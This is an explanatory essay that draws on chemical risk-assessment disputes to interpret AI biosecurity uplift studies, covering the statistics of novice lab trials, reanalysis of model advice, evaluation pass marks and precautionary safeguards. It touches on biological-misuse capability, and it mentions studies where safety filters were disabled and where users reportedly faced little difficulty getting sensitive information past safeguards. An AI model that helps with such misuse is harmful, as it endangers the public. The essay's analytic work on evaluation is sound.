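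In a companion paper, *Interpretations of primary carcinogenicity data in 29 trichloroethylene risk assessments* (2001), Rudén found that assessors also interpreted the same data differently "surprisingly often". Some of these disagreements were about statistics, as with the mouse tumours in the glyphosate dispute. Others were about whether a result in laboratory animals was toxicologically relevant, like the dispute about Th17 cells. The assessors also interpreted studies of people differently.

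The 29 assessments suggest that giving every assessor the same studies would not be enough to produce the same verdict. They also make it harder to dismiss the bisphenol A dispute as an exception. But they all concerned one solvent, so they do not show how often assessors of other chemicals disagree.

### The intermediate choices in AI evaluations

AI evaluators make similar choices between running a test and announcing a verdict. The parallels in this table are inferences from the chemical disputes:

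| Choice in an AI evaluation | Closest equivalent for bisphenol A | How it can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task that stands in for the harm | Immune cells or sperm count | A model may help people much more with written questions than with laboratory work |
| Human baseline | Untreated animals | A model adds less to the performance of people who already have good tools or training |
| Effort spent drawing out the model's ability | The extra factor of 2 for harms that begin at lower doses | A quick test may miss much of what the model can do |
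| Pass mark | The 40% benchmark and the uncertainty factors | The same score can be above one evaluator's mark and below another's |

The choice of task raises the same problem as the Th17 cells. A high score on virology questions is an intermediate endpoint, and producing a working pathogen is much closer to an apical one. An evaluator who reasons like EFSA would act on the score if other evidence linked it to real ability. One who reasons like EMA would first want evidence that people using high-scoring models do better in a laboratory.

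An evaluator needs a larger safety margin when it has put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities. After only a day of trying, it could lower the score at which it treats the model as dangerous, to allow for abilities it missed, much as EFSA halved its limit. Better supporting software made GPT-4 Turbo about fourteen times as successful at exploiting one class of software flaws, so halving the score would have been far too small a margin in that case.

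AI evaluators have no good equivalent of the conversion from mice to people. Toxicologists can measure bisphenol A in the blood of both, although BfR and EFSA disagreed about which measurements to trust. Evaluators would need to estimate how well real attackers would perform from how well volunteers perform in a trial, but they can't recruit real attackers for comparison.

A reader can trace a disagreement between two evaluators by changing one choice at a time, as with the rats in EFSA's procedure. Suppose (all the figures are invented) that two evaluators test the same model:

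- Evaluator A uses written questions and spends weeks preparing the model. Novices answer 20% correctly with a web search and 60% with the model, an uplift of 3. A's pass mark is 2, so it announces that the model has crossed the threshold.
- Evaluator B uses a laboratory task and spends a day preparing the model. With a web search, 20% of novices succeed, and with the model 24% do, an uplift of 1.2. B's pass mark is 5, so it announces that the model has not crossed.

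If B adopted A's pass mark of 2, its result of 1.2 would still be too low. If B also spent weeks on preparation and 30% of its novices then succeeded, the uplift would be 1.5, still below 2. If B instead copied A's questions and preparation but kept its own pass mark of 5, it would get 3, which is also too low. B would agree with A only if it changed both the task and the pass mark, so they could not resolve the disagreement by arguing about only one of them.

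Outsiders can trace a disagreement this way only when evaluators publish their figures. EFSA and BfR published enough for others to recalculate both limits and find where the calculations differ. Ho and Berg could not do the same for the Anthropic trial with the apparent pass mark of 125%.

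## Read the study itself: one laboratory trial, opposite conclusions

People can draw opposite conclusions even from a single study with published figures. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI users completed the main tasks, compared with 7% of the others. Some readers took this as evidence that biology demands physical skills that AI can't supply. Others thought it showed only that the models of 2025 were not good enough. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, describes "a positive trend" in favour of AI in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

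The figures support a more modest conclusion than any of these. AI is unlikely to have increased novices' success several times over, but the trial was too small to show whether AI doubled it.

### What the participants did

Most participants were undergraduates from around Boston, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

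The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and they could not ask another person for help, even on an online forum. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

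The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The tasks were separate exercises, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues acknowledge in the trial's full paper that completing all three would not have shown that a participant could set up a laboratory and make a virus alone.

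### What the trial found

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

On the main measure, the P value was 0.759. This is the probability that the AI users would do at least this well, relative to the others, if AI made no difference. Nine people completed the core tasks, and if AI did nothing, each of them was about equally likely to be in either group. The question is then roughly how often nine coin tosses produce four or more heads:

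382 / 512 ≈ 75%.

The exact calculation, which accounts for group sizes, gives 75.9%. If one more AI user and one fewer person in the internet group had succeeded, the AI users would have been ahead.

None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and AI users completed it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But this was one of many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

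Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI users were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks (plausible range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). The model gave a 78% probability that AI helped with the core tasks at all.

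The raw success rate was lower with AI, at 5.2% compared with 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79. The statistical model's estimate is positive because it also uses results from the tasks at which more people succeeded, where AI users mostly did better. Combining the tasks is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all laboratory work. If it helps people look after cells but not choose DNA, the combined estimate is too favourable to AI.

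### What a trial of this size can detect

A study's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI users would complete the core tasks. With a difference that large, about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power. Experts and professional forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected far more people to succeed than actually did.

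Suppose that AI really doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% standard for significance, and 0.84 comes from a power of 80%. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317.

The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as it had. The researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and would have required about 250. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

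The trial was large enough to detect a much bigger effect. By the same formula, about 53 people per group could detect a fivefold increase, from 6.6% to 33%, with 95% power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that level of power for studies of dangerous uplift, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about.

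They also recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test before they claim safety. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. The plausible range for the trial's main result was 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The trial could therefore reassure an expert body that worries only about fivefold increases, but not one that worries about a doubling. Whether a doubling matters depends partly on how many people attempt an attack, which the trial did not measure.

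The same range includes the possibility that AI made novices only a quarter as likely to succeed, so the result does not justify alarm either. The null result for farmers who used glyphosate was uncertain in the same way.

### How people have interpreted the result

People who find the trial reassuring often emphasise tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as "significant barriers" for non-experts, though it describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. The trial offers some support for this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

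Other researchers think this reassurance is dangerous. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures.

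Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are easy to acquire, citing the 7,500 students who compete each year to engineer biological systems. Most of those students presumably have teachers, unlike the novices in the trial. But the trial supports the paper's argument in one respect. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at DNA assembly, although part of that task is done entirely on a computer.

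Active Site's own interpretation emphasises how far people got. Its summary reports that the AI users had higher success rates at 16 of 17 steps within the tasks, while Hong and colleagues report 21 of 22. This sounds like overwhelming evidence, but the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few able participants can raise a group's success rate at many steps. The AI users also did better at four of the five tasks. If each task were a coin toss, one group chosen in advance would win at least four of them

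6 / 32 ≈ 19%

of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real effect.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, describes signs that AI helped with individual steps, but also argues in a piece for METR that the current risk is lower than most experts had thought from benchmarks alone. Several people lowered their estimates somewhat after seeing the result. The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

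Some critics think novices were the wrong people to test. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* guesses that the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack will already be almost capable of one without it. Someone with partial training can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. But there are far more novices than trained biologists.

Righetti acknowledges that the trial addressed only one threat and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts. Those studies will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

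The remaining objection is that the models were too old. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running, according to Righetti, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the end of 2026, the models most participants used were well over a year old. The models' age alone doesn't show that newer ones would help people more, but other researchers could investigate this using the participants' saved conversations.

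### The wrong advice in the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of those conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It concentrated on the part of DNA assembly done on a computer. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them.

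The trial's records suggested that the AI users had done this well. Of the 77, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then produced the right DNA, a success rate of

12 / 56 ≈ 21%,

so it looked as though most had failed because they lacked laboratory skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, they found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. Four others had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The number who could have succeeded was therefore

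60 − 27 − 4 = 29,

and their success rate was

12 / 29 ≈ 41%.

In the transcripts, the AI models frequently gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial with better models could find more uplift.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the task. That would be about 1.8 times the internet group's 18%, whereas in the real trial the AI users did slightly worse than the internet group. The estimate is optimistic because the people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better advice on this step would still not have been enough for most people to finish the core tasks, since only 18% of AI users succeeded at virus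 production.

The reanalysis suggests that physical skill was a smaller barrier than it first appeared, but still a barrier. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilful they were. But 17 of the 29 with a workable plan also failed.

It has mixed implications for Active Site's positive trend. Wrong advice could explain why AI users fell behind at DNA assembly despite doing better on most of its steps. However, the notebooks show that the trial's records included progress that some people had not made. Whether this exaggerated the benefit of AI depends on how often the internet group's records contained the same mistake.

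The case for testing trained biologists is stronger for the models of 2025, because trained people would have been more likely to recognise bad advice. It may weaken as models improve, since a model that answers poor questions well removes one of a novice's disadvantages.

The objection about old models gains the most support, because there is now a specific reason to expect newer models to be more useful. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence about late-2026 models has to explain why those models' better advice would make no difference. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the models' advice, not what people achieved by following it. Good benchmark results had also led experts to expect a larger effect than the original trial found.

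### A computer-based study with similar models

Novices in another study gained much more from models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers from SecureBio, the AI company Scale AI and two universities, tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and worked on longer tasks, some with AI and some without. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

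AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are

0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of

0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%.

Accuracy therefore increased by a factor of about 3.5. This is still a large effect, and the plausible range for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes 1, the value expected if AI made no difference.

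On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other question sets with expert scores. But the AI models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so many novices were evidently not getting the models' best answers. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%.

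Poor use of AI may have reduced the effect in the Active Site trial too, where 40% of AI users never uploaded a picture. However, the heaviest AI users did no better at cell culture than the others, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

In the computer-based study, AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks for which everyone was given the scientific paper the tasks were based on. AI users scored 53%, and the others scored 58%. If AI helps mainly by finding information, its advantage should disappear when everyone already has that information. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

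The two studies used many of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain why only one found a large effect. One study took place on a computer and the other in a laboratory, but that difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because AI users in the laboratory trial also struggled to choose the right DNA, which was computer work. It may matter just as much that most of the written questions came with a list of possible answers, whereas participants in the trial had to work out what to ask and what information the model needed.

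### The Los Alamos pilot

A small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found a difference in favour of the group using AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older model than most of those in the Active Site trial, and five used the internet alone. Both groups had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days.

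On the first attempt, three of the five AI users succeeded, compared with one of the five others. A headline could truthfully report that AI had tripled the success rate. But there are 210 ways to choose four successful people out of ten, and 55 of them put at least three in the AI group. If AI made no difference, the probability of a result this favourable to it would be

55 / 210 ≈ 26%.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded alone. The researchers report that three of the five people in the internet group (60%) had succeeded after two attempts, but their description of the second attempt implies that only two (40%) had.

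Romero-Severson and colleagues recognise that their study was too small for statistical conclusions. They argue that people differ too much in ability and motivation for larger trials to solve this, and that researchers should instead record in detail where AI helps and where it misleads. While they were designing the study, for example, an AI model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, recommend large samples and statistical tests chosen in advance.

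The Active Site trial is a good argument for both comparing groups and keeping detailed records. Researchers could estimate the effect of AI because they had two randomly chosen groups of reasonable size; a detailed account of ten people would not have shown how large the effect was. They also found wrong advice about DNA in the conversations and notebooks they had kept, which they would have missed if they had looked only at success rates.

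Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because there is little room for improvement if most people succeed anyway. Active Site's core tasks met this condition, but only five people in the internet group succeeded. Doubling that number would have meant just five more people, which is difficult to distinguish from luck.

### How to rank the evidence

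SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, trials of people in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. It also considers a study's size. SecureBio thinks a weekend experiment with ten friends in a rented laboratory is hardly better than an anecdote, and that the Active Site trial was the only laboratory study so far with enough participants.

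The tiers also differ in cost. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large laboratory trial costs millions. Righetti's figures suggest the difference can be smaller. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, a trial needs new participants and several more weeks for every new model.

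Trials and benchmarks are most useful together. If a trial shows the steps where a model misled people, researchers can test later models with questions about those steps. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether the models of 2026 repeated the mistakes of 2025. If the answers to such questions turn out to predict how much people improve in later trials, evaluators could estimate a new model's uplift without running a trial each time.

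SecureBio's ranking alone is not a good reason to let the Active Site trial overrule the computer-based study, because the trial had little chance of detecting a doubling. SecureBio warns that people may read a result as "no risk" when the study's design could not have revealed the risk. The ranking is more useful for choosing which study to run next than for deciding which of two existing studies to believe.

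Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. Both tasks measure knowledge of geography, but they support different claims. Likewise, a model that finds the errors inserted into LAB-Bench's protocols may not be able to help a person whose experiment has failed.

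Batalis's questions are also useful for checking claims in a study's own summary. The summary of the computer-based study says that 89.6% of AI users "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, those users gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because some may have had trouble without mentioning it. They were also answering test questions, not planning an attack. The finding supports the claim that safeguards rarely hindered people on these tasks, but not the paper's broader conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

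Similarly, Hong and colleagues conclude that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' success, but the Active Site trial supports this only if "substantially" means much more than double.

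## Find out which mistake each body was set up to avoid: titanium dioxide and AI safeguards

When a study leaves a question open, as the Active Site trial did, an expert body can raise a false alarm about something harmless or miss a real danger. Two bodies that agree about what the evidence shows can still reach opposite verdicts if they worry about different mistakes.

Titanium dioxide is a white powder that manufacturers add to icing, sauces and chewing gum to improve their colour. In May 2021, EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* announced that the agency no longer considered the powder safe in food because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU's ban on using it in food took full effect in August 2022. Regulators in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as well as JECFA, reviewed much the same research and saw no reason to stop people eating it.

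### How EFSA reversed its verdict

EFSA had reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. Its full opinion, *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021), recounts that the agency then had no concern about DNA damage or cancer from eating the powder. EFSA reviewed new studies in 2018 and 2019 and kept that view. But it wanted better evidence about reproduction, so the European Commission asked companies for data, and they commissioned a large study of rats. Doses of up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day had no effect on the rats' fertility or the development of their young.

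By then, however, EFSA had new guidance on nanoparticles, which are particles less than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Titanium dioxide powder contains some, so EFSA now treated studies of pure titanium dioxide nanoparticles as relevant. The companies' study, which EFSA had asked for, found no harm to reproduction, but EFSA reversed its verdict for a different reason.

The powder can seem to contain few nanoparticles or many, depending on how one counts them. In 2016 EFSA put them at less than 3.2% of the powder by mass, and in 2021 at less than 50% by number. Both figures could describe the same powder. Suppose that half the particles are 50 nanometres wide and half are 200. The larger ones are four times as wide, so each weighs 4³ = 64 times as much, and the nanoparticles make up only

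1 / (1 + 64) ≈ 1.5%

of the mass.

EFSA's panel concluded from the combined evidence that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, though they do not seem to cause gene mutations. It found no clear link between these effects and the particles' size or shape, so it could not say which particles were harmless. It also could not tell whether there was a safe dose.

The body absorbs very little of the powder, probably less than 1%, but the panel estimated that absorbed particles have a half-life of 200 to 450 days. If the body clears them at a steady rate, someone who eats the powder every day will eventually carry

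200 / 0.693 ≈ 290 to 450 / 0.693 ≈ 650

times the amount absorbed in a day (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). FSANZ's *Titanium Dioxide as a Food Additive* (2022), by the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, objects that the long half-lives came from studies in which researchers injected nanoparticles into rats' veins. When rats swallowed them instead, only about 0.05% of the dose was still in their bodies a week later.

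### Whether studies of nanoparticles count

The other agencies gave studies of pure nanoparticles little or no weight. JECFA examined them and decided they were not relevant to the powder people eat. According to Health Canada's *Titanium dioxide (TiO2) as a food additive*, many of the worrying studies used forms of titanium dioxide that manufacturers are not allowed to put in food, and others used food-grade powder that had first been broken into smaller pieces.

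Researchers usually break up the powder in water with ultrasound, a technique called sonication, and give the mixture to animals. FSANZ objects that food manufacturers don't sonicate the powder, and that sonicated powder would whiten food poorly, because the pigment works best when its particles are about half as wide as the wavelength of visible light. It also objects that ultrasound creates reactive chemicals in the water, which might damage cells by themselves.

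The choice affects how to read a French study from 2017. Rats drank food-grade titanium dioxide, dispersed in liquid with ultrasound, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for 100 days. Four of the 11 treated rats developed small clusters of abnormal glands in the colon, which can be an early step towards cancer, and none of the untreated rats did. In two later studies, rats ate the powder in their feed at doses up to 100 times higher and showed no such effect. EFSA concluded that the powder may cause these clusters when researchers disperse it in liquid. FSANZ gave the feeding studies more weight because people eat titanium dioxide in food.

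JECFA also argued that tests of the ordinary powder should reveal any harm from its nanoparticles, since these make up between 11% and 45% of the particles. This is a good argument unless the nanoparticles stick together in the feed and separate in a person's gut. EFSA thought that conditions in food and in the gut might affect how many separated, and did not know how many loose nanoparticles the rats in the feeding studies were exposed to. FSANZ cites an experiment with artificial digestive fluids in which the particles formed clumps up to half a millimetre across. More experiments like this could show which agency is right, regardless of their views on false alarms.

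### What each body did with the gaps

Once the agencies had set aside the nanoparticle studies, they had little direct evidence on whether titanium dioxide damages DNA. FSANZ acknowledges that nobody had tested for genetic damage in animals fed the food-grade powder in their diet. Two studies gave it to rats through a tube and two injected a similar powder into mice, and none of the four found genetic damage.

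Tests on cells were hard to interpret. In one negative test, the particles never entered the cells. FSANZ recognises that this may make the result less convincing, or may mean that the powder is harmless because it cannot reach the DNA. FSANZ's summary says that cell studies of food-grade powder found no evidence of genetic damage, but this is true only of the studies FSANZ counted. Its report also mentions ten published cell studies of food-grade or similar powder, with both positive and negative results, which FSANZ left out because Health Canada had judged them unreliable.

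JECFA acknowledged that the standard tests were designed for ordinary chemicals and may not suit particles that barely dissolve, and that a negative result in animals is hard to interpret if nobody can show that the particles reached the tissue. It then relied on a US study from 1979, in which mice and rats ate very large amounts of a similar powder for two years without developing more cancer. This makes sense because cancer is the main reason to worry about DNA damage. Faced with much the same problem, EFSA pointed out that nobody had done a suitable cancer study of nanoparticles.

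The UK's advisers agreed with JECFA. The Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the safety of Titanium Dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024) relies on a sister committee's review of DNA damage, which found no high-quality study that followed international guidelines and properly described the nanoparticles in the food-grade powder. That committee still considered the risk low.

The agencies also disagreed about a daily limit. EFSA said it could not set one, and JECFA said none was needed. The Committee on Toxicity divided the highest dose in the rat reproduction study by 100 to get a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram. It estimated that children who eat the most titanium dioxide could get up to 2.6 times this limit. It still thought a risk unlikely, because it had probably overestimated their intake and set the limit cautiously.

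The wording of each verdict indicates which side had to prove its case:

| Body | Verdict | What it would have needed for the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA | Could not rule out a concern about DNA damage | Good evidence that the powder does not damage DNA |
| Health Canada | No conclusive evidence of a concern for health | Conclusive evidence of a concern |
| FSANZ | No evidence to suggest a concern for health | Credible evidence of harm from food-grade powder |
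| JECFA | No convincing evidence of DNA damage | Convincing evidence of DNA damage |

All four verdicts could be true at once. If researchers had never tested the powder, nobody could rule out a concern or have conclusive evidence of one. EU law also encourages EFSA's wording. The law allows an additive only if the available evidence raises no safety concern, so unresolved doubt counts against the additive.

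The burden of proof does not explain the whole disagreement, though. EFSA concluded that titanium dioxide particles have the potential to damage DNA, while the UK's advisers found little evidence that particles of any size do. The two bodies disagree about what the studies show, and they would still disagree if they worked under the same law.

### Inductive risk

No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

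Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they announce a conclusion. One example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of missing a danger.

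The agencies faced a similar choice about whether to include nanoparticle studies. Pure nanoparticles may be more harmful than the powder, so including these studies made a false alarm more likely, but leaving them out made the agencies more likely to overlook a real effect.

The UK's advisers objected to EFSA's verdict partly on these grounds. FSANZ quotes them as calling it "highly risk adverse [sic] based on the weak evidence available" and warning that it might worry the public unnecessarily, which is one of the harms of a false alarm.

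### A threshold for restricting

A simple formula shows how the costs of the two mistakes determine how much evidence is enough. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C1 the cost of a false alarm and C2 the cost of a miss. A body that permits the substance expects to lose p × C2, and one that restricts it expects to lose (1 − p) × C1. Restricting is better when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

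which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose that two bodies both think there is a 5% probability that an additive is dangerous. One considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is

1 / (1 + 99) = 1%,

and it restricts the additive. The other considers a miss nine times as bad, so its threshold is

1 / (1 + 9) = 10%,

and it does not. They agree completely about the evidence.

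The formula also works backwards. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% and still wants a restriction must consider a miss at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm (0.95 / 0.05). Asking people whether they accept that ratio is often easier than asking how cautious they are.

None of the agencies published a probability for titanium dioxide, so outsiders cannot calculate their ratios. But the harm from a mistaken food ban seems fairly low, since the powder only improves the look of food and manufacturers can change their recipes. Even a small probability of DNA damage might therefore justify a ban. A mistaken ban would do more harm in medicines, many of which contain the same pigment, because replacing it could cause shortages. When the EU banned the pigment from food, it let drug companies keep using it. A regulator could defend both decisions without believing that titanium dioxide is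 any safer in medicine than in food.

The formula is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and no experiment can show that the probability of danger is below that. Anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe could then justify almost any restriction. A body should therefore have to give some evidence for even a rough estimate of the probability before multiplying it by a very large harm.

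### Whether scientists should leave the costs to others

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is, and the people who have to act on it can judge how bad a mistake would be. Scientists often cannot judge this themselves, because different people will use the same finding for different decisions. Evidence that a vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for giving it to animals but not to children.

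Food agencies already try to divide the work like this. An official who opened JECFA's 2023 meeting reminded the experts that risk managers, not risk assessors, decide what to do about uncertainty. EFSA likewise said that it was not banning titanium dioxide. But both bodies announced a conclusion about safety without giving a probability, so each had already decided how much doubt was acceptable.

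Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted a claim, namely that the probability is 5%. This isn't very convincing, because reporting a rough estimate doesn't commit anyone to acting as if the danger were real or unreal. Douglas's argument is a better reply. By the time scientists calculate a probability, they have already decided how to read doubtful slides and which studies to include. In an invented example, the probability that titanium dioxide damages people's DNA might be 5% if the nanoparticle studies count and 0.5% if they don't. A politician who receives only one of these numbers can't undo the scientists' decision about which studies to include.

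Jeffrey's proposal is still worth following as far as possible. EFSA showed with bisphenol A that a panel can publish a probability. If EFSA had done the same for titanium dioxide, giving one figure with the nanoparticle studies and one without, other governments could have applied their own judgment of how bad each mistake would be.

### Precautionary safeguards for AI

AI companies have faced the same choice about how to treat unresolved doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for biological and other weapons, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant capability threshold, but said that "clearly ruling out" the danger was not possible in the way it had been for earlier models. Under its policy at the time, the company had to treat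 a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise.

Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out computer tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" ability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies reasoned as EFSA had, but with milder consequences. The EU took titanium dioxide out of food, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI released their models with extra safeguards. The formula can explain why a company might do this. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger would cost 1,000 units, needless safeguards would cost 10 and needlessly withholding the model would cost 200. If either measure would prevent the harm completely, the thresholds are

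10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1% for adding safeguards, and

200 / (200 + 1,000) ≈ 17% for withholding the model.

A company that thinks the danger has a 5% probability would add the safeguards and release the model. The weak point is the assumption that safeguards work perfectly. If they would stop only half the harm, releasing the model with safeguards at a 5% probability would leave an expected loss of

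0.05 × 500 = 25 units,

in addition to the cost of the safeguards. A critic who objects to such a release may therefore agree with the company about the model's abilities and doubt only the safeguards.

The rules have changed since then, at least at Anthropic. Its current policy requires it to justify the remaining risk by the benefits of its models, so it has to weigh both mistakes openly, though it still decides how much each one matters. OpenAI still applied its 2025 framework to Astra. It did not need to rely on precaution to settle doubts about Astra's ability in cyberattacks, because the model had broken into real software in tests.

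AI developers mostly judge their own models, so outsiders who want to follow Jeffrey's advice depend on developers to report the probability separately from the harm a wrong verdict would do.

### Which results would change the conclusion

Critics complained in 2025 that developers did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions, or say which results would have led to different ones. OpenAI, for example, reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on most of the biological tests OpenAI reported, but the company did not say why these scores fell short of the threshold, or what score would have reached it.

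Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous biological abilities and published results from six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic published pass marks for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. One was the apparent pass mark of 125% that had puzzled Ho and Berg.

Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a company thinks danger is improbable or tolerates a higher probability of it. A company could also raise its pass mark after seeing a high score, and nobody outside would know. If it publishes the mark in advance, it has to defend any later change.

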